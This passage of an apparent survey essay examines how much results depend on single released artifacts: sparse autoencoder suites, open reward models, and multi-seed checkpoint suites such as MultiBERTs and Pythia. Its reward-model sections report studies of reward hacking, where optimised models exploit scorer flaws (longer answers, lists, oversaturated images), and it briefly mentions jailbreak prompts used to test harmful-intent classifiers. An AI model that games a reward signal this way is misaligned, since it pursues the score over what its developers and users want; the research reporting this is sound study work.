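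Unstable latents mattered less than stable ones in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of latents, making the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable ones still worsened the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more. The unstable latents mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation and fragments of words, though there are exceptions, such as Paulo and Belrose's court citations.

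Unstable latents are more than noise. Together, they occupy much the same region of the activation space in every autoencoder, but each autoencoder divides the region differently. Two surveyors could likewise map the same field accurately using different axes, though neither set of axes is a feature of the field. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 100 true features, 20 of which lay in one shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Shared regions can therefore cause instability, but the experiment doesn't show that they cause all of it in real models.

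Some latents correspond to something that exists apart from the autoencoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied 13 released transcoders, including some from Gemma Scope 2, and found that many latents nearly copied single neurons in the MLP. These copies were a minority of the latents, but they were active so often that they typically made up around half of all latent activity in later layers.

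Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had 32,000 latents, 9,800 of them reappeared in the second transcoder, and 78% of those were copies of neurons. Making the transcoders 32 times as wide, with a million latents each, little more than doubled the number that reappeared, to 22,000, or about 2% of the total, and 48% of those were copies of neurons.

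A transcoder seems to find some of the model's real units and add many others that depend on the seed. The extra ones can still be useful. Transcoders had latents for particular two-word phrases, while hardly any neurons did. These results don't show whether the same is true of the residual stream, which has no neurons to compare with the latents. Some JumpReLU latents also reappeared without matching any neuron, which Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain.

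### What the extra seeds show

The groups that fit parton distributions publish error sets so that users can see how far a prediction might shift. The closest equivalent in Gemma Scope 2 is a set of autoencoders retrained with different seeds. McDougall and colleagues provide these for the four chosen layers, but for only one combination of width and sparsity.

A user can repeat an analysis on each copy. Suppose one latent picks out 90% of requests for medical advice. If the closest latents in the other copies pick out 88% and 91%, the result probably doesn't depend on the seed. If they pick out 30% and 45%, the result is specific to that autoencoder. The spread across copies is an estimate of the part of the artifact deviation $\sigma_a$ from the first section that the random seed causes.

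A few copies give only a rough estimate of that spread. With three copies and normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate.

The spread also applies only to the width and sparsity at which it was measured. Paulo and Belrose found that wider autoencoders and those with more active latents agree less across seeds. A user who checks a result at 16,000 latents and then relies on an autoencoder with a million might therefore be far too confident. The other layers have no extra seeds.

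Even training with hundreds of seeds would not reveal a mistake in the shared recipe, such as in the penalty on frequent latents or the choice of training text. Physicists' replicas also vary the data, but in the seed studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, each autoencoder saw the same data in the same order, so their results leave out some of the variation a complete rerun would produce.

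The makers of a suite can also use extra seeds to improve the autoencoders they release. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that were most likely to reappear, and trained the result briefly. The new autoencoder was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations almost as well. This method requires several training runs, but users still download a single autoencoder.

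### No agreed measure of quality

McDougall and colleagues write that there is no consensus on a reliable metric for judging autoencoders. This makes it harder for users to choose one. They report how accurately each autoencoder reconstructs activations for a given number of active latents, and how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. They also have a language model describe each latent from examples and then use the description to predict which other texts will activate it.

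These measures can disagree about which method is better. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a simpler replacement for an MLP that keeps only its most active neurons and applies a small learned correction. The transcoders came closer to the MLP's actual output, but the simpler replacement kept the model's final predictions closer to the original. Someone who cared only about predictions would therefore pick the wrong method if they compared only reconstruction. Kornblith and colleagues found a similar problem in vision, where ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which public checkpoints had the best frozen features.

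A good description score isn't enough either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some latents still got high description scores, but hardly any reappeared with a new seed.

In artificial data, researchers know the true features and can count how many an autoencoder finds. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test with 128 true features in which TopK autoencoders found 98.4% when they kept 20 latents active and only 23.4% when they kept 50. On real activations, keeping more latents active normally improves the reconstruction, so the setting with the best reconstruction may be bad at finding the true features. The test was small, and its numbers may not hold for language models.

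*SAEBench* (2025) combines several measures because there is no single one to rely on. Besides reconstruction and descriptions, it tests whether a few latents are enough to classify a text, how often absorption happens, and whether suppressing latents can remove knowledge from a model or stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Neuronpedia hosts the results alongside its labels and demos. Users still have to decide which test most resembles their own task.

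### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith and colleagues asked whether autoencoders help with the practical task of recognising when a user wants something harmful. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Both sets included jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), but the test set used different ones. The test set also included new kinds of harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

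The usual tool for such a task is a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's activations. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chats closed about half the gap.

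The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues quickly notice that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. The team fixed the data before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe too.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that ordinary classifiers did at least as well in tests on 113 classification tasks. Simple methods were about as good at finding misleading patterns in data, where Smith and colleagues had found the autoencoders helpful. They add in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction quality may be a poor guide to usefulness.

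Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments don't really test autoencoders. Even a perfect set of latents might not make a classifier with few inputs generalise better, since harmful intent could involve many concepts at once. Marks argued that a fairer test would let a person read the latents' labels and decide which latents a classifier may use. Marks and others had done this to keep gender from influencing a classifier that predicts people's jobs, without using any data labelled by gender. But Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had also worked well on that task.

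Marks's objection is a good one for the classifiers that used one or 20 latents, but it doesn't explain all the results. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. That probe could use everything in the reconstruction, but it still did significantly worse on the new prompts than a probe on the original activations. The autoencoder had apparently lost some information the task needed.

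In reply to Marks, one member of Google's team said that the team had changed its mind only partly because of the harmful-intent result. Other attempts had also failed, and the successes seemed narrow or were mostly about generating hypotheses. The team had lowered the priority of research on improving autoencoders and thought the field had invested too much in them. By the end, Marks and another participant agreed that autoencoders are more like a clustering method than a way to discover the directions a model really uses.

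Results in 2026 are still mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues find that studies disagree partly because they compare autoencoders with different alternatives. In one test of steering a model into a chosen language, a simple method that works directly on the activations scored 84.5 and an autoencoder-based method scored 42.3. However, the two methods changed different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a simple probe when the target is known in advance. They think an autoencoder is more worthwhile when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

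Gemma Scope 2, the larger suite, came out later in the same year as the post with the negative results, and all six of its authors had signed that post. They said they were now less interested in new kinds of autoencoder than in using autoencoders to debug strange behaviour. They also suggested using the suite to look for practical tasks on which autoencoders can be compared with simple methods.

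### How much work depends on a few suites

There seems to be no published count of how many papers use each suite. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that many of the studies they surveyed used an existing autoencoder to edit a model or build a system instead of training a new one. Several of their main examples use Gemma 2, the model family that the first Gemma Scope covered. This suggests that the field depends heavily on a few releases, though it doesn't show the extent of that dependence.

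Researchers also keep working on old models. In 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, released in 2019. They needed 96 autoencoders, so cost may explain the choice better than lock-in does. All 13 transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's main comparison are for models that use all their weights for every word, whereas most leading open models now use only some of their weights at a time. Results from the well-studied suites may not hold for these newer models. After a preliminary look at a few of them, Shabalin and Piotrowski doubted that transcoders are worth using on such models.

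More suites became available in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* covers two models of the newer kind, and DLM-Scope covers diffusion language models, which generate text by removing noise step by step. A finding that holds in suites from different makers is better supported than one that holds only in Google's, especially if the makers used different types of autoencoder.

Individual autoencoders in the smaller suites may be less reliable. Those in *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* were trained on 110 million tokens each, compared with a billion in Gerasimov and colleagues' standard setup. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents falls early in training and then levels off, at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An autoencoder whose training stops early may therefore have more latents that a new seed would not reproduce, and a user who has an autoencoder from only one seed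 can't tell which ones.

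## Reward models

A released reward model is more like the Inception-v3 copy used to compute FID than like an autoencoder suite, because it outputs a score. People use these scores both to train models and to evaluate them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In best-of-$n$ sampling, which needs no training, the language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the user keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Both methods can use a downloaded reward model. *Apertus* (2025), for example, describes an open language model whose developers used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as a source of rewards instead of training their own reward model.

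Other researchers use reward models for evaluation. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) uses two of them, HPSv2 and ImageReward, to measure the quality of its generated images. A reward model can also stand in for human judges. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, although the two research fields rarely cite each other. As with FID, a score means little unless everyone uses the same copy of the model, and that copy's quirks affect everyone's results.

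Using the same scorer for both training and evaluation creates a conflict. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains image generators on a human preference score, HPS, and also reports HPS among its evaluation measures. A higher HPS after such training shows only that the optimisation worked, so evidence of better images has to come from the other measures.

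Nobody seems to have ranked open reward models by use, but some names recur in work from 2025 and 2026. For text, they include the Skywork-Reward series, ArmoRM and Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The download page for another text model, LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, showed 62,006 downloads in one month. For images, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) lists ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 as widely used.

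### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising a language model too hard against a fixed reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

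The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero for the original language model and grows as its mix of responses changes. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

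where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If quality peaked at the best of 16 responses, the whole gain would therefore be gone at the best of about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted an experiment that went up to 60,000.

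Random error alone would not produce the fall in true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing responses with higher proxy scores then raises the average true score half as much as the average proxy score, however strong the selection. A fall requires errors that get worse in the responses that optimisation favours, such as a length bonus that keeps growing after extra length has stopped helping.

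The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may have shared blind spots that would not show up in the gap between their scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with the 70-billion-weight Nemotron reward model as gold and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, the true gain $\Delta$ over the original language model satisfies

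$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With $p = 1$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises that limit by only 37%.

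In their experiments, which covered the same range, the best gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, though for the smallest proxies $\log M$ itself fitted about as well. Collecting much more data of the same kind therefore postpones the problem only a little. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

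In image generators, the damage is visible. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a generator trained on HPSv2 whose score kept rising even though its images became garish and oversaturated at around step 160. In language models, the symptom is often longer answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores largely by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

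Optimizing against a proxy reward does not always reduce true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score is wrong everywhere but still ranks all responses correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. It also cites an analysis in which true quality may improve throughout optimization, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions.

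### Benchmark accuracy and the trained model

Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy, which is how often the model gives the best response the highest score. In vision, ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which public checkpoints had the best frozen features, and reward-model accuracy has a similar weakness.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. They then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average performance on those tests. That is a strong result, although the models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

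Malik and colleagues found the benchmark much less informative about RLHF. They trained the language model Tulu 3 8B with 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse language models, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about equally good ones. Several of the highest scorers barely improved Tulu. Those were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model as Tulu but was trained differently afterward. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own language model rather than download the checkpoint.

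*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Best-of-$n$ depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. RLHF also depends on the gaps between scores. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, training gets very little signal. The paper proves that the minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes this minimum ten times longer.

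Researchers used ArmoRM as the true reward and made a copy that kept its rankings but squeezed its scores closer together. The copy ranked every response pair correctly, yet a language model trained with it improved more slowly than with reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of that model's response pairs correctly. One of these less accurate reward models even worked better than ArmoRM itself for the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts). With longer training, however, the gains from such reward models level off sooner, and they can start to make the language model worse.

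Across the squeezed copy and the five inaccurate reward models, the true improvement after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. With only six reward models, the negative correlation is compatible with no relationship, and the deliberately squeezed copy helped make it negative. In a second experiment, more relevant to people choosing a reward model to download, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. The best reward model varied from one language model to another, so no single ranking could have been right for all of them.

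Errors also differ in how much they matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a wrong score has little effect if the language model almost never writes the response. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because training might otherwise get stuck on it. The accuracy measures they designed to account for this usually predicted RLHF results better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

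Several groups report that their new benchmarks predict the performance of trained models better than existing ones do. On one dataset, *R-Align* (2026) finds a correlation with RLHF results of 0.37 for ordinary accuracy and 0.95 for a score that also checks the reward model's stated reasons. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares 17 reward models. An existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' performance, while the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports a much better correlation for its own test than for others. Each group tested its own benchmark, so an independent comparison of all three would be more convincing.

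### Ensembles and shared errors

Averaging several reward models is an obvious remedy for the flaws of a single one. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different the averaged models have to be. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per task and size.

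The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Users would not have learned from a benchmark score that the choice of model mattered so much.

The researchers then used the largest reward models to choose among summaries of Reddit posts. A bigger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat an ordinary one:

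| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the gain from averaging. In the terms of the first section, five reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model share that model's errors, and averaging them removes only the randomness of the last step. (A new pretraining seed also changed which texts the model saw, so these runs varied more than the autoencoders in the previous section did.)

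Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. In one set of human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After RLHF with an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for summary quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All five members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so the errors could not be detected from disagreement between them.

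The results also depended on the judge. PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data, detected more damage from RLHF than the bigger reward model trained on the same preferences. A judge that shares its data with the training signal can therefore make the results look too good.

Later research has mostly looked for ensembles that take less computing time. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions in which all members share one network and differ only in their final layers or in small add-ons. But Eisenstein's results suggest that the members of these ensembles also share most of their errors.

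### Values inherited from the base model

Developers normally make a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model, and the reward model keeps some of the original's tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". Even when the same developer trained one model of each kind on the same preferences, the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love"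 highest.

The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before instruction training. To see whether preference data removes it, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it in their tests, but the gap between Alibaba's Qwen and the other two remained with that much data. One-word answers are an artificial test, and they don't show how much a long answer on a topic like tax law would change.

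Judging by their names, at least 16 of the 21 leading entries in the RewardBench 2 table come from three model families, with nine from Llama, four from Gemma and three from Qwen. A researcher who confirms a finding with nine Llama-based reward models may therefore have far fewer than nine independent checks.

### No true value, but cheap replacements

Geneticists can check a reference genome against real chromosomes, but there is no equivalent object for checking a reward model. People disagree about what makes a response good. Averaging more reward models would bring the result closer to their developers' typical choice, which may not be right for any one person. Some questions do have right answers, sometimes several. The RewardBench 2 test includes requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and well above any wrong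 answer.

Gehrmann argues that reward models that encode an organisation's own policies, such as when to refuse a request, can't meaningfully be compared. This is a good reason to limit the uses of a shared reward model. The Apertus team used the Skywork reward model only for uncontroversial prompts, where most people agree on what a good answer looks like.

Replacing a reward model also takes far less work than replacing a genome build. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reached the top of the original RewardBench leaderboard with only 80,000 comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a 1.7-billion-weight model that beat the best earlier 70-billion-weight model on average across seven benchmarks, though its training data included 26 million curated comparisons. A developer who uses a reward model only for training can switch before the next run and has no old coordinates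 to convert.

Reward models that have become standard measures are hard to replace, as the image-quality metric FID has been. *HPSv3* (2025) presented a successor to HPSv2 and reported less reward hacking in image generators trained with the new model. More than a year later, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* still listed HPSv2 among the widely used reward models.

### Why a common open scorer still helps

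A public scorer lets laboratories compare their methods directly, since errors that affect both equally cancel out. It also lets outsiders look for the errors that don't cancel. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* tested how well the three popular image scorers understand pictures, and on some of the tests all three scored within about two points of 50%. Christian's team could compare values across ten reward models only because the weights were public. *RewardBench* (2024) had already argued for open evaluation as a way to learn which values these models contain.

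Publishing the training data makes other faults visible. Skywork removed 4,957 comparisons, about 6% of its original set, because their wording overlapped with RewardBench prompts, and released new models trained on the rest. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 75.8 before the correction and 75.3 after on the newer RewardBench 2, whose prompts are mostly unseen. The overlap therefore hadn't made the model much better at judging new responses, but it did give users reason to distrust the model's score on the original RewardBench.

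## Checkpoints and repeated training runs

Autoencoders and reward models both start from a language model. Most researchers study a single released checkpoint of that model, but their conclusions often sound broader. For example, "BERT has learned some grammar" could mean that the file Google released in 2018 has, or that Google's training recipe tends to produce models that have.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, separate claims about the artifact from claims about the procedure, which here means the recipe. Let $L(s)$ be the performance of the model that the recipe produces with seed $s$. A claim about one released model concerns $L(s)$ for one seed. A claim about the recipe usually concerns the average over all the seeds that somebody might have used:

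$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_S[L(S)]$$

The gap between $L(s)$ and $\theta$ is the shared error described in the first section, so a researcher with only one checkpoint can't measure it by adding test questions.

Often a claim about one model is enough. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot reveals private text from its training data needs to test only that chatbot, not models from other runs of the same recipe. But one model isn't enough to support a claim about the recipe itself, such as that a new way of training reduces bias.

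### Twenty-five copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that researchers fine-tuned for tasks such as finding the answer to a question in a passage. By 2021, thousands of papers had reported results on it, mostly using a few public checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues at Google ran an early large test of how much the choice of checkpoint matters. They trained BERT 25 times with the same recipe, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The team released all 25 final models, plus 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs.

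They could not repeat the original recipe exactly because the original training text was no longer available, so they used a newer collection gathered in the same way. They also trained for longer and used long passages from the start, whereas the original run used short ones for the first 90% of training.

On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. It beat all of them at recognising when two questions mean the same thing, but did worse than them on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in passages. The first result could easily be luck, because a 26th model trained the same way as the other 25 would fall outside their range about once in every 13 tests, and there were ten tests. The SQuAD result could reflect the change in training setup, since the new models were trained more on long passages. Sellam and colleagues think both randomness and the training setup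 may have contributed.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

If 25 models each answer 720 questions, there are 18,000 answers, but they are not 18,000 independent pieces of evidence. Answers from one model share its quirks, and answers to one question share that question's quirks. Sellam and colleagues therefore introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty from both sources at once:

1. Draw 25 runs at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
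2. Draw the same number of test questions as before, also with replacement.
3. Calculate the average score of the drawn runs on the drawn questions. To compare two methods, calculate both averages and subtract.
4. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the paper). The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. The p-value for an improvement is the share of repetitions in which the difference goes the wrong way.

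Step 1 depends on whether the second method modifies the finished models from the first. If it does, the runs come in pairs, and the bootstrap draws the same runs for both methods. A seed that happens to produce a bad model then lowers both averages, so much of its effect cancels in the comparison. If the second method needs new models trained from scratch, the runs aren't paired, and the bootstrap draws them separately for each method.

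With only one checkpoint, step 1 draws the same run every time, so the method reports no uncertainty from training at all.

### A bias measurement that depended on the run

Sellam and colleagues then used the 25 models to study gender bias. They built systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score is the correlation between a system's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the share of women in that occupation in the United States. A score of 0 means no relationship.

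Accuracy varied little between runs, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one of these checkpoints could have reported that BERT has almost no gender bias on this test, or a great deal, and either report would have been accurate for the checkpoint tested.

The researchers tried to reduce the bias by training each finished model for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped pronouns. The scores then ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. In the paired comparison, the average fell from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001, so the method works for this recipe. But the ranges of scores before and after the extra training overlap. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a laboratory that compared one random model without the extra training to one random model with it, from a different run, would conclude about a fifth of the time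 that the extra training had increased bias.

They also trained 25 new models on the altered text from the beginning. These had a lower average bias than the models that got the treatment at the end, but whether the difference counts as significant depends on what the bootstrap redraws:

| Redrawn | Difference in bias score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
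| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

A researcher who repeated the training 25 times but treated the 60 occupations as fixed would have reported a clear benefit from starting training again. This is Clark's language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in a new setting. The p-values suggest that the choice of occupations added more uncertainty than the choice of runs, so testing more occupations would probably have helped more here than training more models.

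### Pythia's checkpoints and data order

The MultiBERTs repeat one recipe at one size. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite from the open research group EleutherAI, instead has one run at each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. A second set of eight models uses a version of the Pile without near-duplicates.

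Each of the 16 models comes with 154 checkpoints. EleutherAI saved one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Within each set, models of every size were trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs the text used at each step. The tool matters because the Pile has about 334 billion tokens and the models were trained on only 300 billion, so a count of how often a name occurs in the full Pile would include text that was not used in training.

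Publishing the order of the training data makes new kinds of experiment possible. Biderman and colleagues tested whether a passage's position in training affects how likely a model is to memorise it, and found that it does not. They also went back to a late checkpoint, changed most masculine pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones, and retrained only the last 7% or 21% of the run. This reduced bias on the targeted benchmark. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the public data order, which is the same across Pythia's models, as a reason for choosing Pythia over other suites.

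EleutherAI had to train the suite twice because some settings in an early release differed between model sizes for no good reason, including the batch size and whether the learning rate fell all the way to zero. A difference between a small and a large model might therefore have come from the settings. After retraining the models with consistent settings, EleutherAI found no difference in benchmark performance, and it kept the old weights online. Earlier results about the finished models' abilities probably still hold, but anyone following up an early paper about how the models changed during training has to check which version it used.

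The 154 checkpoints from one run all share a seed, so comparing them doesn't reveal how results vary between seeds. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that after 65,000 steps, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters became better at questions about terms that were common in the training text, while most smaller models showed no such link. The original suite can't show whether the change would come at the same step with another seed.

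### Fifty small Pythias

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Together with the originals, this makes ten runs per size and about 7,000 checkpoints. A new seed changed both the starting weights and the way the software packed documents into training sequences, so the runs can't show which of the two matters more.

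Most averages were stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, larger models did better except on tests that were too hard for all of them, and learning sped up and slowed down at about the same training steps. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations to track when information such as parts of speech and named entities appeared. The classifiers' scores followed nearly the same course at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99.

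Individual answers were much less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. At the end of training, kappa between runs was about 0.5. On a four-option test with a chance agreement of 25%, two models with this kappa give the same answer to about 62.5% of the questions, so they can have almost identical scores and still disagree on more than a third of the test. If a study uses only one run of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, its explanation of why the model gets a particular question wrong may apply only to that run.

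Agreement was higher (about 0.7) around step 1,000, when the models still knew very little. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answers at this stage, so agreement between runs isn't evidence that the models have learned something.

Scores on gender bias also varied a lot between runs. The researchers attribute this to small, imperfect tests rather than real differences between the models. Sellam and colleagues, by contrast, traced much of the variation in their bias score to the pretraining run. The two studies used different models and tests, so both may be right.

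Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, went wrong. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. That alone would be weak evidence, since a few of 200 scores should fall outside this limit by chance, but they were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. Two failures in the ten runs at this size is a worrying share for a laboratory that can afford only one run, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

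In both runs, statistics of the weights began to look unusual long before accuracy fell. The researchers fitted a statistical model that divides training into five phases, and the time a run spent in each phase almost perfectly predicted its final accuracy. But a good fit is easy to get with five adjustable numbers and only ten runs. The prediction also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so it would not have saved much computing time.

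The extra runs stop at 410 million parameters because the researchers could not afford larger ones. Pythia's finding about common terms appears only at 2.8 billion parameters and above, so the extra runs can't show whether it depends on the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but did not publish the checkpoints.

### Ai2's newest release

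Pythia's models are weak by current standards. Even the largest does about as well as guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, so researchers can't use Pythia to study how models learn that material. On November 30, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, which it presents as Pythia's approach applied to newer models. The models come in five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, the training data, the code and the evaluation results.

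*Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of the technical report, adds that the release includes training logs and the state of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. With that state, a user can resume a run from the middle as if it had never stopped. The release omits the models that Ai2 trained further for mathematics and the code for that training. Ai2 reports that a 2.7-billion-parameter model of this kind scored 77.3% on a set of competition problems, but outsiders have no checkpoint they can use to verify the figure.

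Olmicro's model sizes are harder to compare with each other than Pythia's because Ai2 trained larger models on more text, from 423 billion tokens of pretraining for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest. Differences between the smallest and largest models may therefore come from size, the extra text or both. Comparing the two after equal amounts of text doesn't fully solve this, because by then the small model has finished pretraining, with its learning rate at zero, while the large one is still near the beginning.

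Ai2 fitted a trend line to the four smaller models, and it predicted the largest model's benchmark average to within 0.3 points. But the list of contents includes no repeated pretraining runs, so users can't tell whether a second 2.7-billion-parameter model would fall as close to the line.

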